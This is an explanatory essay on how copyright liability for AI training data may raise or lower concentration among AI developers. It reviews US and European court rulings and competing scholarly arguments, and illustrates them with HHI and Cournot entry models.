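# How legal liability for training data changes market concentration in frontier AI

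## How training data creates legal liability, and what concentration means

Training data is the text, images, sound and code that an AI model learns from, and much of it is under copyright. The companies that build the most capable models have copied huge numbers of books, news articles, photographs and recordings, often without permission, and many of the owners have sued. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a running map of the litigation, showed 138 such suits in the United States on August 29, 2026, against defendants ranging from Microsoft to the voice-cloning start-up Lovo. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reported eight new suits that month.

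A developer's legal exposure is the damages, settlements, legal fees and court orders it may face over its training data. This exposure could affect competition as well as authors. If only a few rich companies can bear it, copyright law affects the number of frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available at the time. That number may in turn affect safety, since a few companies are easier to supervise than many, but each holds more power. People disagree about whether legal exposure limits the number of frontier developers and about how that number affects safety.

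### Why training involves copying

Most of the disputed systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that write by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, follows the judge's description of how LLMs are made and used. The developer collects and stores a vast amount of writing, then trains the model by running that writing through it, and the finished model answers users' requests.

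A developer copies a book at least twice before training a model on it. Downloading or scanning the book makes the first copy, and saving a cleaned version, with page numbers and duplicate text removed, makes the second. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a number and sends the sequence to the chips. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make later predictions slightly more accurate. The finished model consists of these parameters and does not include the book files, although models do memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them.

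A US copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so a developer without a licence infringes as soon as it downloads a copy, unless a defence applies. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or genres, so anyone may learn and use what a book teaches, but a developer's software can learn it only by copying the text.

*Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) splits the dispute into acquisition (how the company got the work), training (what it did with the work) and output (what the model can produce). A developer can win on one and lose on another. Shimel runs a publishing company and declares an interest, but government lawyers on the other side divide the dispute in much the same way.

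### Direct and secondary liability

A developer that copies a book to train a model, and has no defence, commits direct infringement because it did the copying itself. Secondary liability is responsibility for infringement by others. A company is contributorily liable if it knew of the infringement and helped or encouraged it, and vicariously liable if it had the power to stop the infringement and made money from it. Courts worked out much of the law on secondary liability in cases such as Grokster, on file-sharing software, and Cox, on an internet provider, where the defendants had not copied any songs themselves.

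AI companies face both kinds of claim. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of more than 500 songs. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their secondary claims in March 2025 because the publishers had not specifically alleged any infringement by third parties (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). She later let them pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when users of its chatbot Claude generate copyrighted lyrics (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*).

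Secondary liability tends to grow with the number of users, so it is largest for the largest services, while direct liability for training grows with the number of works copied. A start-up that trained on the same million books as Google would face the same claim with far less money to pay it. Because direct liability does not grow with sales, it is a fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms.

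### Fair use

The main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges invented it and Congress later wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act. The defendant has to prove it, and the court weighs four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it adds something new or serves a different purpose instead of replacing the original.
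2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels and songs get more protection than factual writing.
3. The amount of the work the defendant used. Training takes whole works, but courts also look at how much of them the public ends up seeing.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Developers rely heavily on the Google Books case. Google scanned whole library books, let the public search them and displayed short snippets. The federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2015 that this was fair use, because the search tool did something the books did not and the snippets could not substitute for the books.

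Most of the disagreement over AI concerns the fourth factor, where lawyers put forward three kinds of harm. First, a model might reproduce or nearly reproduce a text, so that readers no longer buy the original. Nearly everyone accepts that this counts. Second, the owner might lose the fee that a developer would have paid for a training licence. The usual reply is that this is circular, because every unpaid use costs the owner a fee if we assume the owner was entitled to it. Third, in what lawyers call market dilution, a model might produce so many new romances or news summaries that human authors sell fewer of theirs, even though no output copies anybody's sentences.

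Under the lost-fee theory, each licence a rich developer signs is some evidence that a market for licences exists. That evidence weakens the defence of competitors who have signed none.

### What a losing defendant owes

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses, which are hard to prove, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The judge or jury sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify for them, the owner must normally have registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication, which excludes most of the open web. Damages are counted per work, so ten copies of one novel lead to one award. Courts can also order a defendant to stop using infringing copies or to destroy them.

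These damages apply per work, so large datasets can make the total very large. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by writers, covered roughly 500,000 eligible titles by Shimel's account. Damages would be $375 million at $750 per title and $75 billion at $150,000; Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI assert 10.8 million works. The minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum $1.62 trillion, which no company could pay. The real figure would depend on registration and on what counts as one work. The publishers want damages per article, but the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, and a newspaper issue looks much like a compilation.

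### The rulings up to December 2026

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that US courts have not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Lawyers argue most over the fair use rulings in three cases.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw sued Ross, a legal search engine that three computer science students had founded to compete with it. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of these headnotes to frame legal questions. Each memo paired a question with several passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross won the second and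 third factors, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted, but on the fourth the judge accepted the lost-fee theory and thought harm to a *potential* market for AI training data was enough.

The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware's federal court, heard Ross's appeal on June 11, 2026 and ruled against Ross on September 29. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross, by then defunct, had used Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose and meant to replace Westlaw. The district court had found it beyond reasonable dispute that Ross copied 2,243 headnotes. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves described the use as "minimally transformative at best".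 She also pointed out that Ross's engine found passages in existing opinions rather than generating text.

The rights holders' group Copyright Alliance thinks the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross should worry companies sued over generative AI (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objects that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea. The decision probably threatens frontier developers less than it threatens a small company that trains a specialised tool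 on the data of the firm it wants to displace, because a general chatbot does not replace a novel in the way that Ross hoped to replace Westlaw.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, by contrast, Judge William Alsup in California ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, while claims over pirated copies moved toward trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a reader learning from books. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies, and kept them as a general research library. Alsup held that this was not fair use and that a later plan to train on the books did not excuse it.

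Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Meta won because the record held no evidence of that harm. Yet Chhabria also wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the books it was trained on. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the holding as "usually not fair use", with Meta saved by the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering". That summary captures Chhabria's view but overstates the law, since his remarks about other cases are not binding and Alsup had dismissed this dilution theory, likening it to a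 complaint that schools teach children to write.

Early in 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) observed that judges were converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreed sharply about other issues. The Third Circuit has not changed this, because Ross's tool had a single purpose. The open questions are mostly about the fourth fair use factor and the handling of pirated copies.

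European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are copies for which OpenAI needed permission. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that stores no pictures is not itself an infringing copy.

### The New York Times case and the Justice Department

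The largest pending test is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023 and now joined with suits by other publishers and authors. The court has not ruled on fair use, though both sides have asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial. In October 2026 the news organisations urged the judge not to find fair use, arguing that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, Rijo reported. A ruling may also come in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, where Judge Lee had set a fair use hearing for October 21, 2026, according to the docket page at ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

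On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI's side on training. The statement does not bind the judge. According to Shimel, who relies on Reuters, it was the first time the federal government had taken a position on training in a major AI copyright case.

The lawyers argue that a court must judge each use of a work separately, and that training alone shows nothing to the public. They consider training transformative because its purpose is to build a model that has learned the statistical patterns of language, while an article's purpose is to inform or entertain a reader. They say market harm requires a substitute that closely resembles the protected text, so dilution through competition within a genre does not qualify. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and the lawyers say that on Chhabria's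 logic she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. Even if dilution did count, they think the public benefits of LLMs outweigh it.

Chhabria would answer the Didion comparison by pointing to scale, since one novelist cannot flood a market. The harder problem for the government is that its argument starts by separating training from output. If the two are one continuous activity, the outputs count as part of the harm. Four weeks after the Justice Department filed, the Third Circuit treated Ross's training as an intermediate step toward a competing product and judged it by that product. The decision does not bind a New York court, but it shows that one appeals court has declined to look at training in isolation.

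The Department of Justice also argued that if developers had to buy licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, which would give those companies "an oligopoly on LLM training". It offered no figures for this, and in a footnote it took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially feasible. Its argument covered only training, so it would not by itself protect a developer from liability for getting its books from a shadow library.

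### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

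Suppose lawsuits hit a market shared by five developers. In one scenario, the two smallest close and their customers move to the other three in proportion to those firms' sizes. In another, the lawsuits hurt the largest firms most, and customers switch until all five are the same size.

| Developer | Share before | The two smallest close | Customers leave the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 37.5% | 20% |
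| B | 30% | 37.5% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| D | 10% | – | 20% |
| E | 10% | – | 20% |
| **HHI** | **2,400** | **3,438** | **2,000** |

The same legal rule could raise or lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), depending on which firms it affects. With *n* firms, the HHI is at least 10,000/*n*, so a market of three firms has an HHI of at least 3,333, even if their shares are equal.

### Three markets

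An index needs a market, and the debate over training data tends to run three of them together.

One is the market for frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train models at very large scale. If only the first three count, this market is already far above the 1,800 line. If all five count, the lowest possible score is 2,000, which is still above it. Training at this level takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and that keeps most companies out regardless of copyright law. Copyright can therefore change the frontier market mainly by removing one of these few firms or deterring a new one.

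Smaller models form a second market, with many more sellers. Some are cheap general-purpose systems and some do a single job, as Ross's did. Many are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The main open-weight developers are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and their best models trail the frontier by some months. The best-known European open-weight developer is Mistral, in Paris. Shares of revenue understate the importance of open-weight models, because a free download brings in no revenue. Foreign developers can still be sued in American courts, as Disney has done with the Chinese company MiniMax.

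The third market is for training data, which AI companies buy from publishers, record labels, image libraries and websites. Either the buyers or the sellers can become concentrated. The Justice Department expects compulsory licensing to favour established media companies, because they own so much text. Shimel, who wants developers to pay, sees a similar imbalance in voluntary deals, where News Corp and the Financial Times can negotiate with OpenAI but a small publisher that cannot audit a model or finance a federal lawsuit has little leverage. A duty to pay could therefore strengthen the biggest sellers of data without changing the number of frontier developers.

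## The case that liability protects the largest developers

Legal scholars and economists had explained the reasoning in more detail about a year before the Justice Department warned of an oligopoly. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue that if developers had to license their training data, the largest technology companies could "pull up the ladder behind them". In November 2025, ProMarket, a University of Chicago website on competition policy, ran a symposium on AI licensing with contributions from Christian Peukert, Kristelia García, Matthew Sag, and the law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor, who wrote together.

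Some of these people have interests to declare. Slater worked on public policy at Google until 2022, and Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending copyright cases. Peukert has had research support from Google, but he also belongs to two German collecting societies, including GEMA, which sued OpenAI. Carrier, Slater, Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to treat training as fair use, while Peukert and García want the law to grant licences at a regulated fee. Because they agree on the danger despite these differences, their argument is harder to dismiss as the industry's own.

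### Clearing rights as a fixed cost

If courts held that training needs permission, a developer would have to find out who owns each work, and often it could not. No official registry lists all copyrighted works and their owners, as Carrier and Slater point out. Copyright attaches to a web page automatically, and pages move or disappear. People who comment on Reddit or a local newspaper's site own their comments. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and even for a book in print it may be unclear whether the author or the publisher controls training rights, because neither had training in mind when they signed the contract.

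These transaction costs can prevent a deal even when the owner would accept very little. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became popular, and it had trained the system on more than 2 billion images. Carrier and Slater calculate that giving the company's whole value to the artists would have paid them 50 cents per image, which is less than it would have cost to write to the artist.

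Large copyright owners are easier to negotiate with, but they do not own enough text to train a frontier model. Sag and a co-author estimated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. Sag also doubts that a collecting society could license the rest. ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music in the United States, knows roughly which songs people play, so it can pay the popular songwriters and skip anyone owed less than the cost of a payment. Nobody can yet trace which books or posts shaped a chatbot's answer. A society for AI training would therefore have to split its income among everyone who ever posted online, and most shares would be too small to send.

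The cost of finding rights owners, negotiating and auditing is largely fixed, because a model with few customers needs the same permissions as one with many. If clearing rights cost $500 million, a developer with a billion users would need 50 cents from each, and one with a million users would need $500 from each. Peukert adds that licensing deals take specialised teams, which small firms lack.

Neither Google nor a start-up can license the whole web, so Sag's argument alone applies to both. A large company, however, can license the biggest collections, train on the rest anyway, and defend itself in court if sued. García notes that the Google Books litigation took a decade, which would be "a death sentence for a startup". A small developer may therefore have to give up a use that a court would have found fair.

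A rich company can also sell at a loss for longer. Tang (2021), in *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep*, made this point about music before the boom in generative AI. Apple and Amazon can lose money on songs if the songs help to sell phones or Prime subscriptions. Spotify, which had no such second business, reported an operating loss of $378 million on revenue of $4.1 billion shortly before it listed its shares in 2018, after paying about $3 billion in royalties. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2024) warns that technology companies use content as a loss leader to cement their dominance, and doubts that antitrust law alone can deal with this practice.

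Spotify survived because venture capitalists covered its losses. OpenAI and Anthropic also began without a profitable business to subsidise them and relied on investors. A developer's ability to raise money matters more than its size, and legal exposure may worry investors too.

### Data the largest firms already hold

If liability forced developers to license training data, Google and Meta would have less to buy. Their terms of service let them train AI on what users post, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users, as Carrier and Slater point out. A start-up would have to license comparable material or do without it.

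Google also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. Other developers and academics often got their books from shared datasets, such as Books3, which holds about 170,000 books from unauthorised sources. If courts prohibit the use of pirated copies, every developer would have to obtain and scan books for itself. Carrier and Slater think only the largest technology companies could match Google's collection. Authors would gain little, since a developer needs to buy only one copy of each book, perhaps second-hand.

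The value of each store of data depends on the legal rule. User posts are most valuable if training requires a licence, because users have already granted one. That licence covers only material the users own, so a film clip that somebody uploads to YouTube without permission stays unlicensed. The scanned books would be worth much less under that rule, since the Google Books decision covered a search tool and gave Google no licence to train. The scans are most valuable under the rule in *Bartz*, where training is fair use but downloading from a shadow library is not.

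Only some incumbents have this advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a platform like YouTube or Facebook, yet they make two of the three strongest families of public models, while Meta, with its billions of users, has fallen behind them. Owning platform data has so far been neither necessary nor sufficient to lead. Defenders of the argument can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their early models before anyone enforced a duty to pay for training data, and that a company starting now could not do the same.

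### Exclusive deals and concentrated owners

Licences can also keep data from competitors. A developer might buy the exclusive right to train on decades of news or scientific papers, and Lim warns in *Polyphonic AI Regulation* that firms with exclusive rights to large datasets can deny them to rivals. Peukert thinks a deal can have much the same effect without an exclusivity clause if the largest buyer gets a volume discount or earlier access. Better data then makes a better product, which brings in more users and more revenue to spend on data. The market may eventually tip, meaning that the leader's advantage grows by itself and challengers cannot catch up.

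García expects old archives to become more valuable, because AI-generated text is filling the web and models trained mostly on such text deteriorate. Peukert stresses the value of new material. In a field experiment, he and his colleagues found that personalised news recommendations lost their whole advantage in clicks after a day and a half without new data on what the reader had clicked. News recommendation is an extreme case, since a language model's grammar does not go out of date that quickly, but a developer whose product answers questions about current events will have to keep paying for news.

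There is less evidence that the deals are exclusive. García lists OpenAI's agreement with Reddit among the exclusive ones, but Sag notes that Google also has a deal with Reddit. Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it could not sue for copyright infringement over them. It sells reliable access to the posts. A start-up that cannot afford the fee can still be at a disadvantage, and a ruling that training is fair use would not change that.

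Peukert predicts a "dual consolidation", in which a few publishers control the supply of content and a few AI companies control the demand. Small publishers and independent journalists would be left out.

Tang argues that much copyrighted material already belongs to a few companies. In 2008 four record labels had about 85% of the US market, and six film studios earned more than 80% of box office revenue. By 2021 mergers had left three major labels and five studios. These firms do not compete much on price. Label executives told a US royalty board in 2016 that they had never lowered a proposed rate after learning that another major label charged less. Tang says this is because a streaming service needs the catalogues of all the major labels, so one label's songs cannot replace another's. She concludes that more expensive licences would produce a bilateral oligopoly, a market with a few powerful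 sellers and a few powerful buyers.

Tang's account of the sellers may not apply to training data. A Spotify subscriber who wants Taylor Swift will not accept Katy Perry, but Sag thinks the marginal value of any single book or post to a language model is close to zero. If so, a developer can refuse an expensive archive and buy another, and few owners have the power over AI companies that record labels have over Spotify. Current news and songs for a music generator are probably exceptions. Tang also reports that competition among streaming services increased, and that Netflix's share of video subscriptions fell from 91% in 2007 to 19% in 2019. Many of the new competitors were studios such as Disney, which owned what they showed, so her evidence is at least consistent with costly content favouring companies that already own content.

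### Why a firm might accept a costly rule

A rule that costs a company money can still benefit it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) considers a dominant firm with many small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they supply less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. One example in the paper is an industry-wide wage agreement, which hurts small firms that rely on labour more than it hurts a large firm that relies on machines. Unlike a price war, this strategy is profitable immediately, and it can work even if no competitor closes.

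For a dominant firm that keeps its output constant, their condition is

rise in own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *r*))

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity *r* is the percentage by which rivals' supply grows. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the right-hand side is a third of the rise in rivals' marginal cost. A rule that raises rivals' marginal cost by $3 would then raise the price by $1, and the dominant firm would profit if the rule cost it less than $1 per unit.

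While developers fight dozens of lawsuits, they are buying training licences from owners who have not sued them. Under the lost-fee theory, these deals weaken every developer's defence, because they make it harder to deny that a market for such licences exists. Lemley and Noti-Victor think developers may buy them anyway because the fees put newcomers at a disadvantage. The buyer has already trained its models and has revenue to pay the fees, while a newcomer must pay before it earns anything. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". They say something similar happened in music, where streaming services paid a royalty they arguably did not owe for almost a decade, and Congress then made it compulsory.

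In the full article, *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (2025), Lemley and Noti-Victor develop the idea and consider the objection that an incumbent might have to pay for its past training too. They reply that such a company is by then big enough to afford it and can keep its existing models running in the meantime.

The licensing deals have a simpler explanation, at least in part. Sag points out that developers pay for paywalled articles, a dependable data feed, and permission to summarise current news in answers, all of which a company might want even if it were certain to win lawsuits over training. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that a developer may settle or license for honest reasons, so the deals alone do not prove a plan to exclude competitors. But the deals might still reduce the number of competitors, whatever the developer intended.

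The incumbents' deals harm small rivals only if copyright owners enforce the resulting rule against those rivals. ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) calls that premise flawed.

### A model of entry

The Cournot model, a standard model of competition, shows how a fixed cost can reduce the number of firms. All firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to supply. If the market has size *S* and the firms supply a total quantity *X*, the price in dollars is 1 − *X*/*S*, so the highest price anyone would pay is $1. Supplying an extra unit costs nothing. A firm supplying *x* earns *x*(1 − *X*/*S*), which is greatest when 1 − *X*/*S* − *x*/*S* = 0. With *n* identical firms, *X* = *nx*, so each supplies *S*/(*n* + 1) and earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs.

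New firms enter as long as these earnings cover the fixed cost *F*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1

The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* explains that firms enter only until one more could not cover its fixed cost, so any fractional number of firms is rounded down.

If *S* is $100 billion and *F* is $1 billion, the square root of *S*/*F* is 10, so the market has room for nine firms. If licences and legal work add $500 million to each firm's fixed cost, the square root falls to about 8.16, and the market has room for seven.

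| Number of firms | Earnings per firm before fixed cost | Profit if *F* is $1 billion | Profit if *F* is $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.56 billion | $0.56 billion | **$0.06 billion** |
| 8 | $1.23 billion | $0.23 billion | –$0.27 billion |
| 9 | $1.00 billion | **$0** | –$0.50 billion |
| 10 | $0.83 billion | –$0.17 billion | –$0.67 billion |

The price rises by a quarter, from 10 cents to 12.5 cents. The HHI rises from 1,111 to 1,429, still below the agencies' 1,800 threshold. Each of the seven remaining firms pays $500 million more than before but makes a profit of about $60 million, whereas all nine firms had broken even.

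Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, prove a more general version of this result. In many models of competition, a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more, provided that another firm leaves the market. This is because each exit helps the remaining firms more than the one before. In the table, going from ten firms to nine adds $0.17 billion to each firm's earnings, while going from nine to eight adds $0.23 billion. Lawsuits are among the methods of raising fixed costs that they discuss.

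The model makes the strong assumptions that all firms have the same costs and sell the same product, which is not true of AI developers, and that the law does not affect demand. *S* is the quantity people would take for free, valued at the highest price anyone would pay, so it is far larger than sales, which are only $9 billion with nine firms. The dollar amounts are illustrations, not estimates for AI. According to *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo 2016), a survey of such models, the outcome also depends on how fiercely firms compete on price. Polo adds that when products are identical, free entry tends to bring in too many firms, because newcomers take some of their customers from other firms. A fall from nine firms to seven is therefore not necessarily a loss to society.

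Two further assumptions matter for copyright. First, firms in the model can avoid the fixed cost by leaving the market. This fits future licence fees, but a developer owes damages for past copying even if it leaves. Second, the firms are identical, so the model predicts how many survive but not which ones. The conclusion that the incumbents survive therefore also depends on their advantages in money, data and bargaining power, which the model leaves out.

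### What the argument predicts

If liability does protect the largest developers, several things should follow:

- Fewer companies should start training general-purpose models after large judgments or settlements, and those that stop should mostly be small. Entry should be easier in countries that allow training without permission.
- Legal and licensing costs should take a larger share of a small developer's money than of a large one's. Copyright owners should also sue small developers or demand payment from them. If owners mostly leave them alone, the threat is weak.
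- The largest developers should get exclusive rights or better terms. A publisher that sells the same archive to every buyer at a similar price is not shutting anyone out.
- Judges should cite the incumbents' licences when they reject a newcomer's fair use defence.
- Developers that neither own nor license much data should fall behind. A new company that reached the frontier using only free and lawfully bought material would be strong evidence against the argument, especially if it had little money.
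- Google and Meta should gain on OpenAI and Anthropic as the rules tighten, because they have more data of their own.

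## The case that liability leaves concentration unchanged or reduces it

Three other arguments suggest that liability does little to protect the largest developers, or even helps their challengers. Some copyright scholars think enforceable rights would let specialist companies produce datasets and sell them to developers of any size. Some competition scholars think data has little effect on who can enter the market. And an economic theory about accidents implies that a company with few assets can ignore a judgment it could never pay.

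These arguments are hard to reconcile, so each needs its own evidence. If data hardly matters, a better market for it cannot bring in new developers, and if small companies can ignore judgments, copyright owners have no enforceable rights against them.

### Datasets that anyone could buy

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks weak copyright is more worrying than the partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies that concern competition authorities. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) finds little wrong with these partnerships, which are typically non-exclusive and give newcomers money and computing power. But without enforceable copyright, he argues, producers of good material will struggle to finance it, because it is expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

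Barnett argues in a draft, quoted by the copyright law blog Copyhype (2025), that if nobody can charge for data, only companies that can pay for it out of other revenue will produce it, and few newcomers can copy that kind of business. Suppose a collection of worked medical cases costs $50 million to write. Google could pay for it from advertising and keep it secret. A specialist could instead sell it to ten developers for $6 million each, as long as the buyers cannot pass on copies. A new developer would then pay $6 million for data that would otherwise cost it $50 million to produce. Radsch, who writes about what news publishers should charge AI companies, likewise thinks that regulators helped a handful of companies entrench themselves by failing to enforce intellectual property rights.

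Carrier and Slater's main objection to licensing was the cost of finding and paying millions of owners. Barnett answers that American industries have solved similar problems. ASCAP and a similar body, BMI, date from the early 20th century. From the late 1990s, makers of consumer electronics licensed patents through pools whose plans the antitrust agencies had reviewed in advance. The early pools typically let a patent owner license separately, and their administrators had no stake in the products. The Copyright Clearance Center, an existing licensing body, added some AI rights to its standard licence in 2024. But Barnett sees little reason for developers to join such schemes unless they would otherwise expect to lose in court.

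In its reply to Carrier and Slater, Copyhype argues that licensing looks difficult partly because developers hardly tried it. Meta first sought licences for training material. Its staff then learned that most of the works they wanted were on LibGen, a shadow library, and the company dropped its licensing effort after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described licensing as a "legal/practice/business slog".

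Meta's decision supports Barnett's view that a developer will not pay for what it can take at little risk, but it does not show that a start-up could have afforded the licences Meta was considering.

Copyhype also argues that free data would probably do little for newcomers, because collecting and cleaning it is already expensive. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and spent tens of millions of dollars scanning books to build a collection that its competitors would not have. Few start-ups could afford to do the same. But a developer that could use pirated copies without legal risk would have less reason to scan paper ones, so copyright law probably accounts for part of the expense.

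Barnett and his opponents are largely discussing different data. Barnett discusses datasets that nobody will produce without a way to charge for them, while Carrier and Slater wrote about existing books and web pages, which a licensing duty would make more expensive. A newcomer might save $44 million on the medical cases but owe far more for web pages. Barnett also predicts in his draft that concentration will occur among companies that produce content and data, which may not carry over to frontier models.

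Some producers of new data do not need copyright. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) mentions Mercor, a start-up that connects AI labs with experts who help train models. In September 2025 it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $10 billion. A company that delivers unpublished work privately can rely on its contracts, because the work is never online to be scraped. Barnett (2026), in *The Free Content Illusion*, accepts that contracts or technology could provide the necessary property rights instead of copyright or alongside it. Mercor's success therefore suggests that specialist companies can finance new data, but it is weak evidence that they need copyright lawsuits to do so.

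Enforceable rights may also help sellers less if there are few buyers. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI company that sets prices for content before creators decide how much effort to put into their work. The model leaves out the cost of negotiating, so deals go through. Creators still put in too little effort, because the company makes more profit by paying less and accepting worse material. The most original creators lose the most, since the company prefers representative data. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and divides the money according to what each contributed, although they assume it has full information.

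The model has only one buyer from the start, so it cannot show whether rights would bring in more. But it suggests a difficulty for Barnett's argument, because the specialists in it may need several competing customers before they can help create a competitive industry.

Scale is another problem for Barnett's argument. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes small models, where content providers can negotiate with the developer, from large ones, where negotiation costs too much. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests bargaining over whole collections, or access to them, instead of single works. On this evidence, the argument is more convincing for specialised models than for frontier ones.

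Barnett wants courts or Congress to change the current liability rule by shielding developers from opportunistic lawsuits aimed at statutory damages if they make a good-faith effort to license. A rule that made licensing worthwhile without the threat of a $75 billion judgment might help newcomers even if the current rule hurts them.

### If data is not the bottleneck

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argue mainly against the proposal to make large platforms share data with rivals. They think such rules would address a problem that does not exist.

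Those who expect liability not to increase concentration argue that developers have many sources of data. Common Crawl, a free archive, holds data from 50 billion web pages. Brokers and copyright owners sell more, and new developers can raise money to buy it. By November 2024, seventeen AI labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year. Google had far more user data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot.

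Abbott and Marar also expect developers to need less data. Beyond a certain point, another million examples add little, and the cost of cleaning them keeps rising. The choice of data can matter more than the amount. For example, a face-recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race. Developers can also generate some synthetic data themselves. If Abbott and Marar are right, a developer could license a modest, well-chosen collection instead of the whole web.

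But much of the abundance of data the article describes depends on weak enforcement. It counts web scraping as one way to obtain data, and the free archives consist largely of scraped pages. If courts required a licence for training, a newcomer could still download Common Crawl but might owe money to millions of copyright owners for using it. The article therefore shows that data was easy to get while developers took it without permission. It also warns that the fixed costs of regulation favour large companies. That warning is about privacy law and AI regulation, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of clearing copyrights.

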